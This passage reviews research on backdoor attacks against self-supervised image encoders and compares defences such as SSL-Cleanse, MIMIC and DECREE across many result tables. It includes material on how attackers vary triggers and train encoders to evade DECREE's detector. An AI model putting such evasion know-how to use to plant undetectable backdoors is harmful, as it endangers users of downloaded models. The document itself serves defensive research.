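With BadEncoder, the student that kept the backdoored weights had a higher ASR than its teacher, so plain fine-tuning would have been the better defence. A student that started from fresh weights removed more of the backdoor. The paper's headline claim, that ASR fell from 80.87% to 27.51%, understates the drop for BadEncoder, because 80.87% matches an average over both attacks, while 27.51% is for BadEncoder alone, where ASR began at 99.2%.

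Distillation worked less well against BLTO, whose trigger is optimised to survive training. The ASR fell only from 52.45% to 40.95%, compared with 44.05% to 9.68% for CTRL. Distillation also did poorly on house numbers, where NAD left the ASR at 51.71%. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) also found that distillation performs poorly on that dataset, and attributes this to distillation copying features indiscriminately, which can transfer the backdoor.

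### How MIMIC chooses what to copy

Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, developed the random-weight approach into a method called MIMIC. The suspect encoder is the teacher, and the student has the same architecture. Training minimises

$$L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

on clean images. $L_0$ is the cosine distance between the two encoders' representations of an image, and $L_1$ is the ordinary contrastive loss from SimCLR, applied to the student. Together they teach the student to produce useful representations. $L_2$ is the difference between the attention maps, added up over the layers with a separate weight for each.

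To set those weights, MIMIC estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final representation, meaning how much one reveals about the other. If $m_l$ is the estimate for layer $l$, and $\bar m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all layers, the weight is

$$\beta_l = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\frac{m_l - \bar m}{\sigma}$$

with constants $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. Layers that share more information with the output therefore count for more. Han and colleagues argue that these layers, mostly the last ones, hold the encoder's benign knowledge.

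Their theorem offers little support for this. It states that the mutual information with the final representation never decreases from one layer to the next, which is true for both clean and triggered images in any network where each layer's only input is the previous layer's output. Measurements on a backdoored encoder offer stronger support, since the mutual information rose through the layers for clean images but stayed negligible for triggered ones. However, a backdoor that gives all triggered images nearly the same representation would produce this pattern by itself, because an output that hardly varies carries little information.

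The attention loss seems to matter. When Han and colleagues trained a student with $L_0$ and $L_1$ alone, the ASR was 69.04%, even though the student started from random weights and saw only clean images. Copying a backdoored encoder's outputs on clean images can therefore pass on the backdoor. SSL-Cleanse copies such outputs too, but it also trains directly on stamped images.

### Eight defences on the same encoders

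The MIMIC paper compares eight defences, giving each the same 2,000 clean images (4% of the pre-training data). Two of them, MOTH and a variant of DECREE, train the encoder against reconstructed triggers. Fine-pruning and ANP remove suspicious neurons, and MEDIC clones the network into a new one.

| Defence | BadEncoder: accuracy | BadEncoder: ASR | SSL-Backdoor: accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
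| None | 76.3% | 97.7% | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.2% | 17.5% | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 69.6% | 21.0% | 70.4% | 20.5% |
| NAD | 71.5% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 17.3% |
| ANP | 69.3% | 32.5% | 70.7% | 13.7% |
| MOTH | 59.2% | 24.6% | 63.2% | 19.3% |
| DECREE's trigger | 68.7% | 78.1% | 65.9% | 14.7% |
| MEDIC | 65.8% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 10.6% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% | 74.5% | 9.8% |

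*Averages over six pairs of pre-training dataset and downstream task, from Han and colleagues; their paper calls SSL-Backdoor "BASSL".*

Judging by this table, reconstructing a trigger is hardly worth the effort. Against BadEncoder, both trigger-based defences did worse than plain fine-tuning, and the one using DECREE's trigger left the ASR above 80% in five of the six tests.

Han and colleagues blame the quality of the trigger, because they consider similarity between images much weaker guidance for the search than a label. DECREE also searches only once, on a fixed encoder, so it yields a single trigger, which may be good enough for detection but not for removal. Their explanation is plausible, since some reconstructed triggers matched the originals poorly in Wang and colleagues' classifiers.

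It does not explain the results for SSL-Backdoor, though. DECREE detects BadEncoder's backdoors almost every time and missed SSL-Backdoor in Feng and colleagues' tests, so the triggers it reconstructs ought to be better for BadEncoder. Yet training against them reduced the ASR to 14.7% for SSL-Backdoor and only to 78.1% for BadEncoder. Plain fine-tuning left SSL-Backdoor at 16.9%, so most likely its weaker backdoor fades under almost any further training and the trigger added very little.

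The training procedure might also be at fault. The paper describes the DECREE variant as "reducing the similarity" between clean images and stamped ones. Taken literally, this would push their representations apart, much as the attacker did, which is the opposite of unlearning. The phrase may be a slip for "reducing the distance". Only the code can show which one Han and colleagues ran, and until someone checks it, the 78.1% is weak evidence against reconstructed triggers.

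There are other reasons for caution. Han and colleagues adapted all the rival methods to encoders themselves, and most of those methods were designed for labelled data. They did not test SSL-Cleanse, and they state that no removal defence designed for self-supervised learning existed, although Zheng and colleagues had posted theirs in March 2023. Peng and colleagues' test covered the same attack, the same pre-training dataset and the same three downstream tasks as half of the BadEncoder comparison:

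| Method, CIFAR-10 encoders with BadEncoder | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE's trigger (Han and colleagues) | 76.0% | 67.5% | 85.8% |
| MIMIC (Han and colleagues) | 76.0% | 76.3% | 7.5% |
| SSL-Cleanse (Peng and colleagues) | 73.7% | 69.0% | 3.9% |

*Averages over STL-10, traffic signs and house numbers.*

The two groups may measure ASR differently, but that could explain a difference of perhaps ten points, not eighty. Unlearning a reconstructed trigger can evidently work on these encoders, so the DECREE variant's failure is specific to that variant. MIMIC seems to keep more accuracy than SSL-Cleanse, though nobody has compared them on the same encoders.

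MIMIC slightly raised average accuracy over the six BadEncoder tests, from 76.3% to 76.8%, but only because accuracy on the two house-number tests went up by about 7 points. On the other four tests, it fell by 2.8 points on average. It is unclear why a student trained on 2,000 images would classify digits better than its teacher. The paper also reports MIMIC's effect on clean encoders, but the three accuracies after treatment match those for BadEncoder encoders to the second decimal. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so these results are not good evidence that MIMIC is safe to use on clean encoders.

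### When 10 to 20% is no backdoor

MIMIC left the ASR between 10% and 20% in several tests. Han and colleagues attribute this to normal classifier behavior, since clean classifiers assign a similar share of the same stamped images to the target class. In their distillation study, they also count test images that already belong to the target class. Counted that way, a clean classifier that spreads its mistakes evenly over ten equally common classes has an ASR of 10%, whatever its accuracy, so 10% is the expected result of a perfect repair. MIMIC's results on STL-10 and CIFAR-10, between 7.5% and 12.0%, therefore show no sign of a backdoor, and neither does the 10.6% from plain fine-tuning in the BadEncoder test on CIFAR-10.

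House numbers are harder to judge because the classes are not equally common. Jia and colleagues' clean baseline was 46.11%, so even the 32 to 34% attack success that plain fine-tuning left on house numbers in the BadEncoder tests might not reflect a remaining backdoor. MIMIC reached 12 to 18%, so the baseline clearly varies between encoders. This uncertainty affects the ranking of the defences, because nearly two thirds of the gap between fine-tuning and MIMIC on BadEncoder comes from the two house-number tests. Putting a clean encoder through the same repair and stamping the same trigger on its test images would provide a proper baseline.

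The ASR before repair also matters. When Han and colleagues planted SSL-Backdoor in an encoder pre-trained on STL-10, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was only 20.07%. Chance is about 10% with ten classes, so a defence could remove only about ten points.

### A low success rate without a repair

A defence can also lower the ASR by damaging the encoder. Peng and colleagues applied I-BAU and SAU, two methods for supervised classifiers, to BadEncoder encoders with a classifier attached. On STL-10, the ASR fell from 99.65% to 12.42% with I-BAU and to 7.22% with SAU. Clean accuracy fell from 76.74% to 30.13% with I-BAU and to 21.52% with SAU, which left both classifiers nearly useless.

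Combining the two measures into one score can hide such a failure. In their distillation study, Han and colleagues rank defences by

$$\mathrm{BS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ACC} + \tfrac12\log_2(2 - \mathrm{ASR})$$

where both rates run from 0 to 1. An undefended encoder with an accuracy of 0.76 and an ASR of 0.997 scores 0.38. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes scores 0.51, and I-BAU's result scores 0.60. The score works for comparing defences that keep most of the accuracy, but a defender looking only at the score would prefer guessing to the original encoder.

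Low ASR and high clean accuracy don't guarantee that triggered images get their correct labels back. In work on the *Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues tried to clean individual representations by adjusting them until DeDe's decoder could rebuild the input image from them. Stronger adjustments reduced the ASR to zero but greatly lowered clean accuracy, and at most 0.20% of the triggered images ever received their true label.

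SSL-Cleanse's loss should return triggered images to their true classes. Checking this requires measuring accuracy on triggered images against their true labels, but Zheng, Peng and Han and their colleagues report only the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy in their removal results.

### When the repair is worth its cost

Whether a loss of one to six points is acceptable depends on how often triggers appear and how much harm they do. Let $t$ be the share of incoming images that carry the trigger, and let one success for the attacker cost as much as $k$ ordinary mistakes. Repairing a backdoored encoder pays off if

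$$t\,k\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}} > (1-t)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ACC}}$$

where the two differences are the fall in the ASR and the loss of clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues' averages for SSL-Cleanse on BadEncoder are 95.3 and 5.5 points. If all mistakes cost the same, triggers would have to appear on more than 5.5% of images, which is unlikely outside a deliberate and sustained attack. If a success for the attacker is 100 times as costly, as it might be for a misread stop sign, one triggered image in about 1,700 is enough.

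This assumes that the encoder has a backdoor. If only 6% of flagged encoders do, as in the earlier example with one backdoored encoder in 100, the expected benefit shrinks accordingly while the loss of accuracy stays about the same, and the break-even point rises to roughly one triggered image in 100. With the one-point loss that Zheng and colleagues report, the break-even point would be several times lower, so the disagreement over how much SSL-Cleanse reduces accuracy matters in practice. A defender can measure the loss on labelled images from the intended task before deciding whether to use the repaired encoder.

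## Comparisons across training recipes

SSL-Cleanse's headline figures are averages over encoders from three training recipes, and an average could hide a recipe on which the method does badly. Here are Zheng and colleagues' results for each recipe:

| | BYOL | SimCLR | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored encoders caught, of 200 | 152 | 152 | 146 |
| Clean encoders flagged, of 200 | 25 | 24 | 25 |
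| Detection accuracy | 81.75% | 82% | 80.25% |
| ASR before removal | 46.8% | 50.2% | 46.6% |
| ASR after removal | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Clean accuracy lost, in points | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

*Totals and averages over two attacks and two datasets, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' results.*

Detection accuracy hardly depends on the training recipe. The best and worst recipes differ by 1.75 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of such a difference (about 2.8 points with 400 encoders per recipe).

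The training recipe may still affect detection by changing how strong the backdoor is. On CIFAR-10 with the CTRL attack, SSL-Cleanse detected the backdoor in 39 of 50 SimCLR encoders, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 82%. It detected the backdoor in 37 MoCo v2 encoders (ASR 78%) and 36 BYOL encoders (ASR 60%). With the SSL-Backdoor attack, BYOL had the highest ASR and the most detections, followed by SimCLR and then MoCo v2. However, the differences are only one or two encoders, and the pattern does not hold on ImageNet-100.

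### BYOL's smaller loss of accuracy

Removal shows a larger difference. BYOL encoders lost about half as much clean accuracy as the others:

| Setting | BYOL | SimCLR | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | 0.33 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | 0.68 | 1.86 | 1.74 |

*Percentage points of clean accuracy lost in removal, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' results.*

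One possible reason is that the unlearning loss resembles BYOL's, since neither uses negatives. For a BYOL encoder, unlearning is therefore similar to continuing its original training. A SimCLR or MoCo v2 encoder loses the negatives that kept different images apart, so similar classes might drift together, although the frozen reference should limit this for every recipe.

Four settings are too few to settle the question, and in one of them MoCo v2 lost the least. If chance decided which recipe came first in each setting, one of the three would come first in at least three settings a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues report no error bars and use only ResNet-18 encoders. The same unlearning settings may also suit BYOL encoders better. Adding negatives to the unlearning loss for SimCLR encoders would test the explanation directly, because the gap should shrink if the explanation is correct.

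Peng and colleagues' independent test used only SimCLR encoders, so it cannot compare recipes. For CTRL on these encoders, they measured an average loss of 3.2 points, about twice what Zheng and colleagues found. This difference between laboratories is larger than the difference between recipes.

### How the recipe shapes the backdoor

SSL-Backdoor relies on training that matches two views of the same image, so Saha and colleagues predicted that it would fail on older recipes that set the encoder a different task. The older recipes they tested were Jigsaw, which learns to reorder shuffled image tiles, and RotNet, which learns to predict how far an image has been rotated. They also tested MSF, which extends BYOL by pulling an image towards its nearest neighbours as well, and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

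| Recipe | False assignments, clean encoder | False assignments, backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 61.6% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 60.1% |
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 50.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 | 64.6% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 20.3% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 20.2% |

*Patched ImageNet-100 images wrongly assigned to the target class, out of 4,950 from other classes; averages over ten targets, from Saha and colleagues.*

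The prediction held, but Jigsaw and RotNet are not practical defences because their encoders are much less accurate. Their low accuracy also weakens the test, because an encoder that barely recognises the target class has little to associate the trigger with. The attack might have failed for that reason rather than because these recipes don't match views.

BYOL had three times as many false assignments as MoCo v2, but it isn't more vulnerable in general. MoCo v2 is the more vulnerable of the two to CTRL's whole-image trigger on CIFAR-10. Much of the further evidence comes from the group that designed CTRL. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compares backdoors in encoders with those in ordinary classifiers. The table lists its results alongside those of the other groups.

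| Attack and dataset | Source | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues, 2022 | 85.3% | – | 61.9% |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues, 2023 | 98.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | Zheng and colleagues | 81.8% | 77.5% | 60.5% |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | Li and colleagues, 2022 | 20.4% | – | 37.9% |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | Li and colleagues, 2023 | 42.4% | 48.1% | 45.1% |
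| CTRL, ImageNet-100 | Zheng and colleagues | 45.0% | 35.7% | 45.1% |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | Saha and colleagues | – | 9.3% | 29.1% |
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100 | Zheng and colleagues | 31.9% | 35.1% | 33.2% |

*Attack success rates. Saha and colleagues' figures are false assignments divided by 4,950.*

On CIFAR-10, CTRL is weakest on BYOL in all three sources. Their ImageNet-100 results are mostly inconsistent, and Saha and colleagues' threefold gap between BYOL and MoCo v2 is absent from Zheng and colleagues' encoders. The training recipe clearly affects how well the attack works, but so do the dataset and the details of training, and no ranking of recipes holds across all the results.

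The best size for a patch also depends on the recipe. In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues varied the patch on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide:

| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 45.6% | 34.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

*Attack success rates by patch size, from Li and colleagues.*

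A patch 10 pixels wide works best on MoCo and BYOL encoders and fails on SimCLR, where the ASR is 0.1%. The patch still moves the SimCLR encoder's representations, but away from the target class. If the encoder ignored the patch, the ASR would be about 10%, as it is for one-pixel patches. At 0.1%, even images from the target class are mislabeled. A defender who looks only at the ASR would mistake this encoder for a clean one.

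These figures are also quite noisy. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ASR for a 5-pixel patch on SimCLR is 33.2% instead of 57.0%.

The backdoor's effect seems to vary less between recipes when the downstream task differs from the pre-training data. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-100. CTRL's trigger reduced accuracy from 53.3% to 18.1% with SimCLR, from 55.7% to 14.3% with MoCo and from 60.7% to 16.4% with BYOL. BYOL's loss of accuracy was similar to the others' even though it had the lowest ASR on the pre-training dataset.

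### What augmentation does to the trigger

All three recipes crop images at random, and the cropping determines how often both views contain the trigger. Saha and colleagues place the trigger at a random position. When Li and colleagues fixed it in the lower right corner instead, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to chance for every recipe they tried.

A 24-by-24-pixel crop can sit in 81 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. All of them contain the whole of a 5-by-5 patch at the centre, but only one contains the whole of a patch in the corner. The chance that two independent crops of this size both contain the whole corner patch is therefore 1 in 6,561. Since SSL-Backdoor needs the trigger in both views, most images with a corner patch contribute nothing to the attack.

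CTRL avoids this problem because its trigger repeats across the whole image. Turning a view grey should still erase the trigger, though, because the trigger changes only the colour channels and leaves brightness alone. Li and colleagues' training does this to each view with probability 0.2, so both views keep the trigger in $0.8^2$ or 64% of cases, which is evidently enough for a strong attack.

Cropping also weakens the repair if the defender stamps images before augmenting them. With half the images stamped, and a probability $p$ that a crop keeps the trigger, the share of updates that act on the backdoor is

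$$\tfrac12 \times p$$

For $p = 0.4$, 20% of updates are useful, so a pass through 5,000 images includes 1,000 useful updates instead of 2,500. Stamping every image would raise the share to only 40%. A trigger like CTRL's, with $p$ around 0.8, gives 40% at the usual stamping rate. Stamping after augmentation gives 50% for both kinds of trigger.

Losing updates to cropping did not prevent removal, since Zheng and colleagues reduced SSL-Backdoor's ASR to 1.14% or less with every recipe. The lost updates could still distort a comparison between recipes. If the defender reuses each encoder's training augmentations, and these crop or recolour to different degrees, some encoders get fewer useful updates than others.

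### Intertwined learning

Li and colleagues (2023) argue that backdoors in contrastively trained encoders differ fundamentally from those in ordinary classifiers. (They count BYOL as contrastive, although it uses no negative pairs.) A classifier trained on labels learns the trigger from the poisoned images and the real classes from the clean ones, almost as two separate tasks. An encoder must learn both from the poisoned images, because only the real content of those images connects the trigger to the target class. If this is right, removing the backdoor might damage the encoder's representation of the target class.

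The first piece of evidence is the speed of learning. In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data, while in contrastive training it fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean images. That similar pace defeats Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that looks for images the network learns unusually fast. When the defence set aside 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training and 2.4% in contrastive training.

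The second difference is where poisoned images lie in representation space. Li and colleagues took clean images of the target class and counted how many of their nearest neighbours were poisoned. For a MoCo encoder on CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbours, as large a share as clean images of the target class. In supervised classifiers, poisoned images were no closer to the target class than any other class was.

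They also cut a SimCLR encoder off at different depths and trained a classifier on what remained:

| Last part of the network kept | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

*From Li and colleagues.*

After the first part of layer 2, the encoder already has more than three quarters of its final accuracy, but the attack success rate is only a few points above chance. Most of the backdoor develops later, which suggests that a repair could concentrate on the later layers. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the encoder extracts trigger and content together at every stage.

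Pruning gave mixed results. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. In a supervised classifier, removing about 240 neurons eliminated the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but in the encoder, accuracy and ASR fell together until hardly any neurons were left. Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning uses only the weights and removes channels whose output could change sharply in response to small changes in input. It reduced the encoder's ASR to 14.3% while accuracy remained at 80.4%. The range of settings that worked was much narrower than for a classifier, but the backdoor was at least partly separable from the encoder's other functions.

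The training method also affects whether a search can find the trigger. Li and colleagues trained a supervised classifier and a SimCLR encoder on the same images, poisoned with a patch trigger. They then ran Neural Cleanse on the supervised classifier and on a classifier built on the encoder. The anomaly index was 4.57 for the supervised classifier and 1.09 for the encoder-based one, which is below the detection threshold of 2. They attribute the failure partly to SimCLR's strong augmentations, which make it hard to recover a stable trigger.

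None of these experiments tests unlearning, and Li and colleagues did not try SSL-Cleanse. SSL-Cleanse's removal results suggest that intertwining is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The frozen reference should protect the target class's clean representations as long as the encoder detects the trigger and the real object with at least partly different features.

Average accuracy could still hide damage to one class. On CIFAR-10, the target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the 1.14 points that SimCLR encoders lost when CTRL was removed could be a loss of about 11 points in the target class and none elsewhere. On ImageNet-100, the target class can account for at most one of the 1.86 points lost, so other classes must have lost accuracy too. Per-class accuracy would show whether the target class loses more than the others, but Zheng and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

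DECREE, which looks for a dense region of triggered images, missed CTRL. Yet Li and colleagues found that on a SimCLR encoder, images with CTRL's trigger formed a much tighter cluster than any of the ten real classes. This is compatible with the overlap they describe, because a tight cluster can lie inside a looser class. It suggests that the dense region was present and that DECREE missed CTRL because the trigger covers the whole image, as Feng and colleagues supposed. However, Chen and colleagues, who developed DEFUSE, state that the density pattern a related detector relies on does not hold for backdoors in encoders trained contrastively on images alone. Li's and Chen's groups may have measured different kinds of density or backdoors of different strength.

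### Masked autoencoders, DINO and transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and both of its false alarms were on ResNet-18 encoders. They did not compare SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL.

Architecture can greatly affect attack success, even among convolutional networks. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CTRL's ASR ranged from 85.3% on ResNet-18 to 38.3% on ShuffleNet-V2, a network designed for small devices, although Li and colleagues describe the attack as insensitive to architecture.

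Many newer encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and relate the tiles to one another. Saha and colleagues used SSL-Backdoor to attack one of these, a masked autoencoder. False assignments rose only from 13 to 82, or from 0.3% to 1.7% of the images, although they reached 291 for one target, the gas mask. Saha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the weak result. A masked autoencoder does not pull two views together, and they retrained the whole network on labelled images instead of freezing the encoder. The change of architecture may be a third reason. Their experiment tested only the attack, and Li and colleagues left masked autoencoders to future work.

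SSL-Cleanse could in principle run on a masked autoencoder, since it needs only a representation for each image. But Saha and colleagues retrained the whole network because a linear classifier on the frozen encoder did badly with few labels. If classes are hard to separate in the encoder's representations, SSL-Cleanse's K-means clusters may not match them.

DINO-type encoders learn by making one network match another network's output for different crops of the same image, without negatives, which is close to how BYOL learns. By Saha and colleagues' reasoning, SSL-Backdoor should work on them. SSL-Cleanse should also suit them well if the similarity between BYOL and the unlearning loss does help. No experiment has tested either prediction.

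Clear results for trigger reconstruction on masked autoencoders, DINO-type encoders or transformers trained on images alone are hard to find. *Poison-then-Hide* comes closest by rerunning DECREE on pre-trained vision encoders. It keeps the threshold of 0.1 but divides the size of the mask by the number of pixels instead of the number of colour values. If Feng and colleagues' mask counts each pixel once, this change triples the relative size of every mask. Their own 10-by-10 white patch would then rise from 0.037 to 0.11, above the threshold, and be missed. Detection rates from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

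Other recent work studies encoders that handle both images and text. *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers for CLIP, a widely used example. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) attacks the encoders inside large vision-language models and reports that a small reconstructed trigger hardly concentrates the encoders' representations.

The lack of tests on DINO-type encoders also affects other defences. DEFUSE judges a suspect encoder using a trusted one, and Chen and colleagues suggest DINOv2 as the trusted encoder. A defender who follows that suggestion must assume that DINOv2 has no backdoors, or at least not the one under investigation.

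## Tests with harder triggers, informed attackers and later fine-tuning

Most encoders in the experiments so far had a fixed trigger, and the attacker had not tried to evade the defence. Researchers also measured the attack success rate (ASR) immediately after the repair. In practice, an attacker can vary the trigger between images, train the encoder to pass a published test, or keep the backdoor inactive until a user fine-tunes the encoder. A backdoor may also respond to triggers that the attacker never planned.

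### Triggers that differ for each image

*GhostEncoder* uses steganography to hide the same short text in every triggered image. The change is faint, covers the whole image and varies with the image's content, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. The attacker then alters the encoder directly, as in BadEncoder, to link these images to a target class.

Qiannan Wang and colleagues, who designed the attack, tested it against SSL-Cleanse's unlearning step. They skipped the trigger search and gave the unlearning step the true triggers, which are better than any a search could supply.

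| Downstream task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR on a clean encoder | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 76.3% | 24.1% | 8.6% | 96.6% | 7.8% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 64.9% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 56.0% | 52.1% | 21.0% | 24.4% | 24.1% |

*Encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, from GhostEncoder; "before" and "after" refer to the unlearning step.*

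On STL-10, the trigger stopped working, but the encoder also lost most of its usefulness. The traffic-sign score of zero is worse than it looks, because the count includes images that really show the target sign. A working classifier should score a few percent, as the clean encoder did. This classifier never chose that label for a triggered image, which fits its accuracy of 5.9%.

The house numbers are weak evidence about whether unlearning works, because the backdoor raised the ASR there by only 3.4 points over a clean encoder, which left almost nothing to remove.

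The loss of accuracy is hard to explain from SSL-Cleanse's design, because half of its updates use unstamped images and train the encoder to keep its original output on them. When Peng and colleagues ran the whole method against BadEncoder, accuracy fell by about five points. Qiannan Wang and colleagues used their own implementation, based on the March 2023 preprint of SSL-Cleanse, and they had an interest in showing that their attack survives. They also applied it to BadEncoder, but they report the result only as a two-dimensional plot, in which triggered images move away from the target class. With an accuracy figure for that run, readers could have told whether GhostEncoder's triggers or the implementation caused the damage.

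Evidence from ordinary classifiers suggests that the damage is avoidable. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on images that carried the true trigger and the correct label. Clean accuracy mostly survived. The repair did not fully remove the backdoor left by Input-Aware, an attack that generates a new trigger for each image. It brought the ASR of the other three attacks close to chance, including WaNet, which warps images in a way that also varies from picture to picture. Fine-tuning on the true trigger therefore does not always remove a backdoor fully, but it can work even when the trigger varies between images.

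When Feng and colleagues planted image-dependent triggers in encoders, the attacks failed. GhostEncoder succeeded on the same downstream task with an approach very similar to one of theirs, so the failure must have come from details of their attacks. However, GhostEncoder's backdoored encoder was only 64.9% accurate on traffic signs, compared with 81.8% for the clean one, and a user with a labelled test set might notice the difference.

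Filtering individual images did little against GhostEncoder. Qiannan Wang and colleagues built a filter that overlays many clean pictures on each input and rejects the input if its predicted label hardly ever changes. On STL-10, this reduced BadEncoder's ASR from 99.7% to 15.8%, because BadEncoder's fixed patch still determines the label after blending. GhostEncoder's ASR only fell from 96.6% to 95.3%.

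DECREE has the same trouble with newer attacks of this type. *DSBA* (2026) introduces another trigger that changes with the image, and every trigger that DECREE reconstructed for it had a relative size above the 0.1 threshold. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a network's activations, caught over 96.9% of BadEncoder's cases but did no better than guessing on DSBA. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) also reports that its trigger evades DECREE, because DECREE assumes a visible patch. Both are attack papers, and neither tests SSL-Cleanse. The claim that DECREE would miss GhostEncoder rests on argument, without a measured trigger size.

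A defender can at least notice when a reconstruction has failed. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use the size of the reconstructed mask to choose how to repair ordinary classifiers. If the mask is compact, they train the network to ignore that trigger. If it spreads over the image, they conclude that no single pattern describes the trigger and instead fine-tune briefly on clean images. The mask was compact in about 71% of their settings.

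Their repair worked no worse on whole-image triggers than on patches. Across four datasets, the ASR after repair averaged 25% for a patch, 18% for a faint blended picture and 20% for a warp, counting only cases in which they had identified the right target class. These averages are a rough guide, because results for single datasets ranged from 3% to 49%. Fine-tuning on clean images may also be a weaker fallback for encoders. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a repair that used only clean images left CTRL's ASR at 33%.

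### An attacker who trains against DECREE

An attacker who knows that DECREE looks for near-identical representations can train the encoder to make the representations of triggered images less similar. Feng and colleagues tested their method against this attack by adding a penalty on that similarity to BadEncoder's training. They trained ten encoders at each penalty strength.

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | ASR | Relative trigger size | DECREE's verdict on the average |
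|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 | Backdoor |
| Low | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 | Backdoor |
| Medium | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 | Clean |
| High | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 | Clean |

*Averages from Feng and colleagues; a relative size below 0.1 indicates a backdoor.*

Evading DECREE lowered the ASR by about 30 points and clean accuracy by almost four. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. But the medium penalty pushed the trigger size well past the detection threshold of 0.1. If trigger size and ASR change steadily between the low and medium settings, the ASR is still about 87% when the trigger reaches that threshold. A backdoor that works on 87% of images, or even on 70%, is still dangerous. The lower accuracy would not reveal it, because a user who downloads an encoder usually has no clean copy for comparison.

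Their explanation is that the attack has two conflicting goals, since triggered images cannot all resemble the target without resembling one another. A short calculation shows how much conflict there really is. Let $u_1, \dots, u_N$ be the representations of the triggered images and $r$ that of the target, all scaled to length 1. Let $s$ be the average similarity of the $u_i$ to $r$, and $\bar u$ their mean. The average similarity $C$ over all pairs, which DECREE measures, is the squared length of $\bar u$, so

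$$C = \|\bar u\|^2 \ge (\bar u \cdot r)^2 = s^2$$

If the triggered images have a similarity of 0.95 to the target, $C$ must be at least 0.90. DECREE's search accepts a trigger only when $C$ exceeds 0.99. A backdoor with $C$ between 0.90 and 0.99 could therefore move images close enough to the target to change their label and still fail DECREE's condition. This means the steep fall in ASR is specific to this attack, and a better attack could lose less. DRUPE, which DECREE also missed, may be an example.

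A higher threshold would catch the medium setting, but it would also flag more clean encoders.

### One backdoor, several triggers

Unlearning a reconstructed trigger removes the backdoor only if no other input can activate it. Abad and colleagues argue that other inputs usually can. They view a backdoor as a region of feature space, the space of vectors that a network computes just before its final decision. Many different images can map to that region, so training the network to ignore the planted trigger doesn't stop other images from activating the backdoor.

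They describe the route to this region by a direction. If $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average feature vector of clean images and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ that of the same images with the trigger, then

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

To check that this direction matters, they shifted the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$ without changing the images. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% with no shift to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to close to 100% at the full distance.

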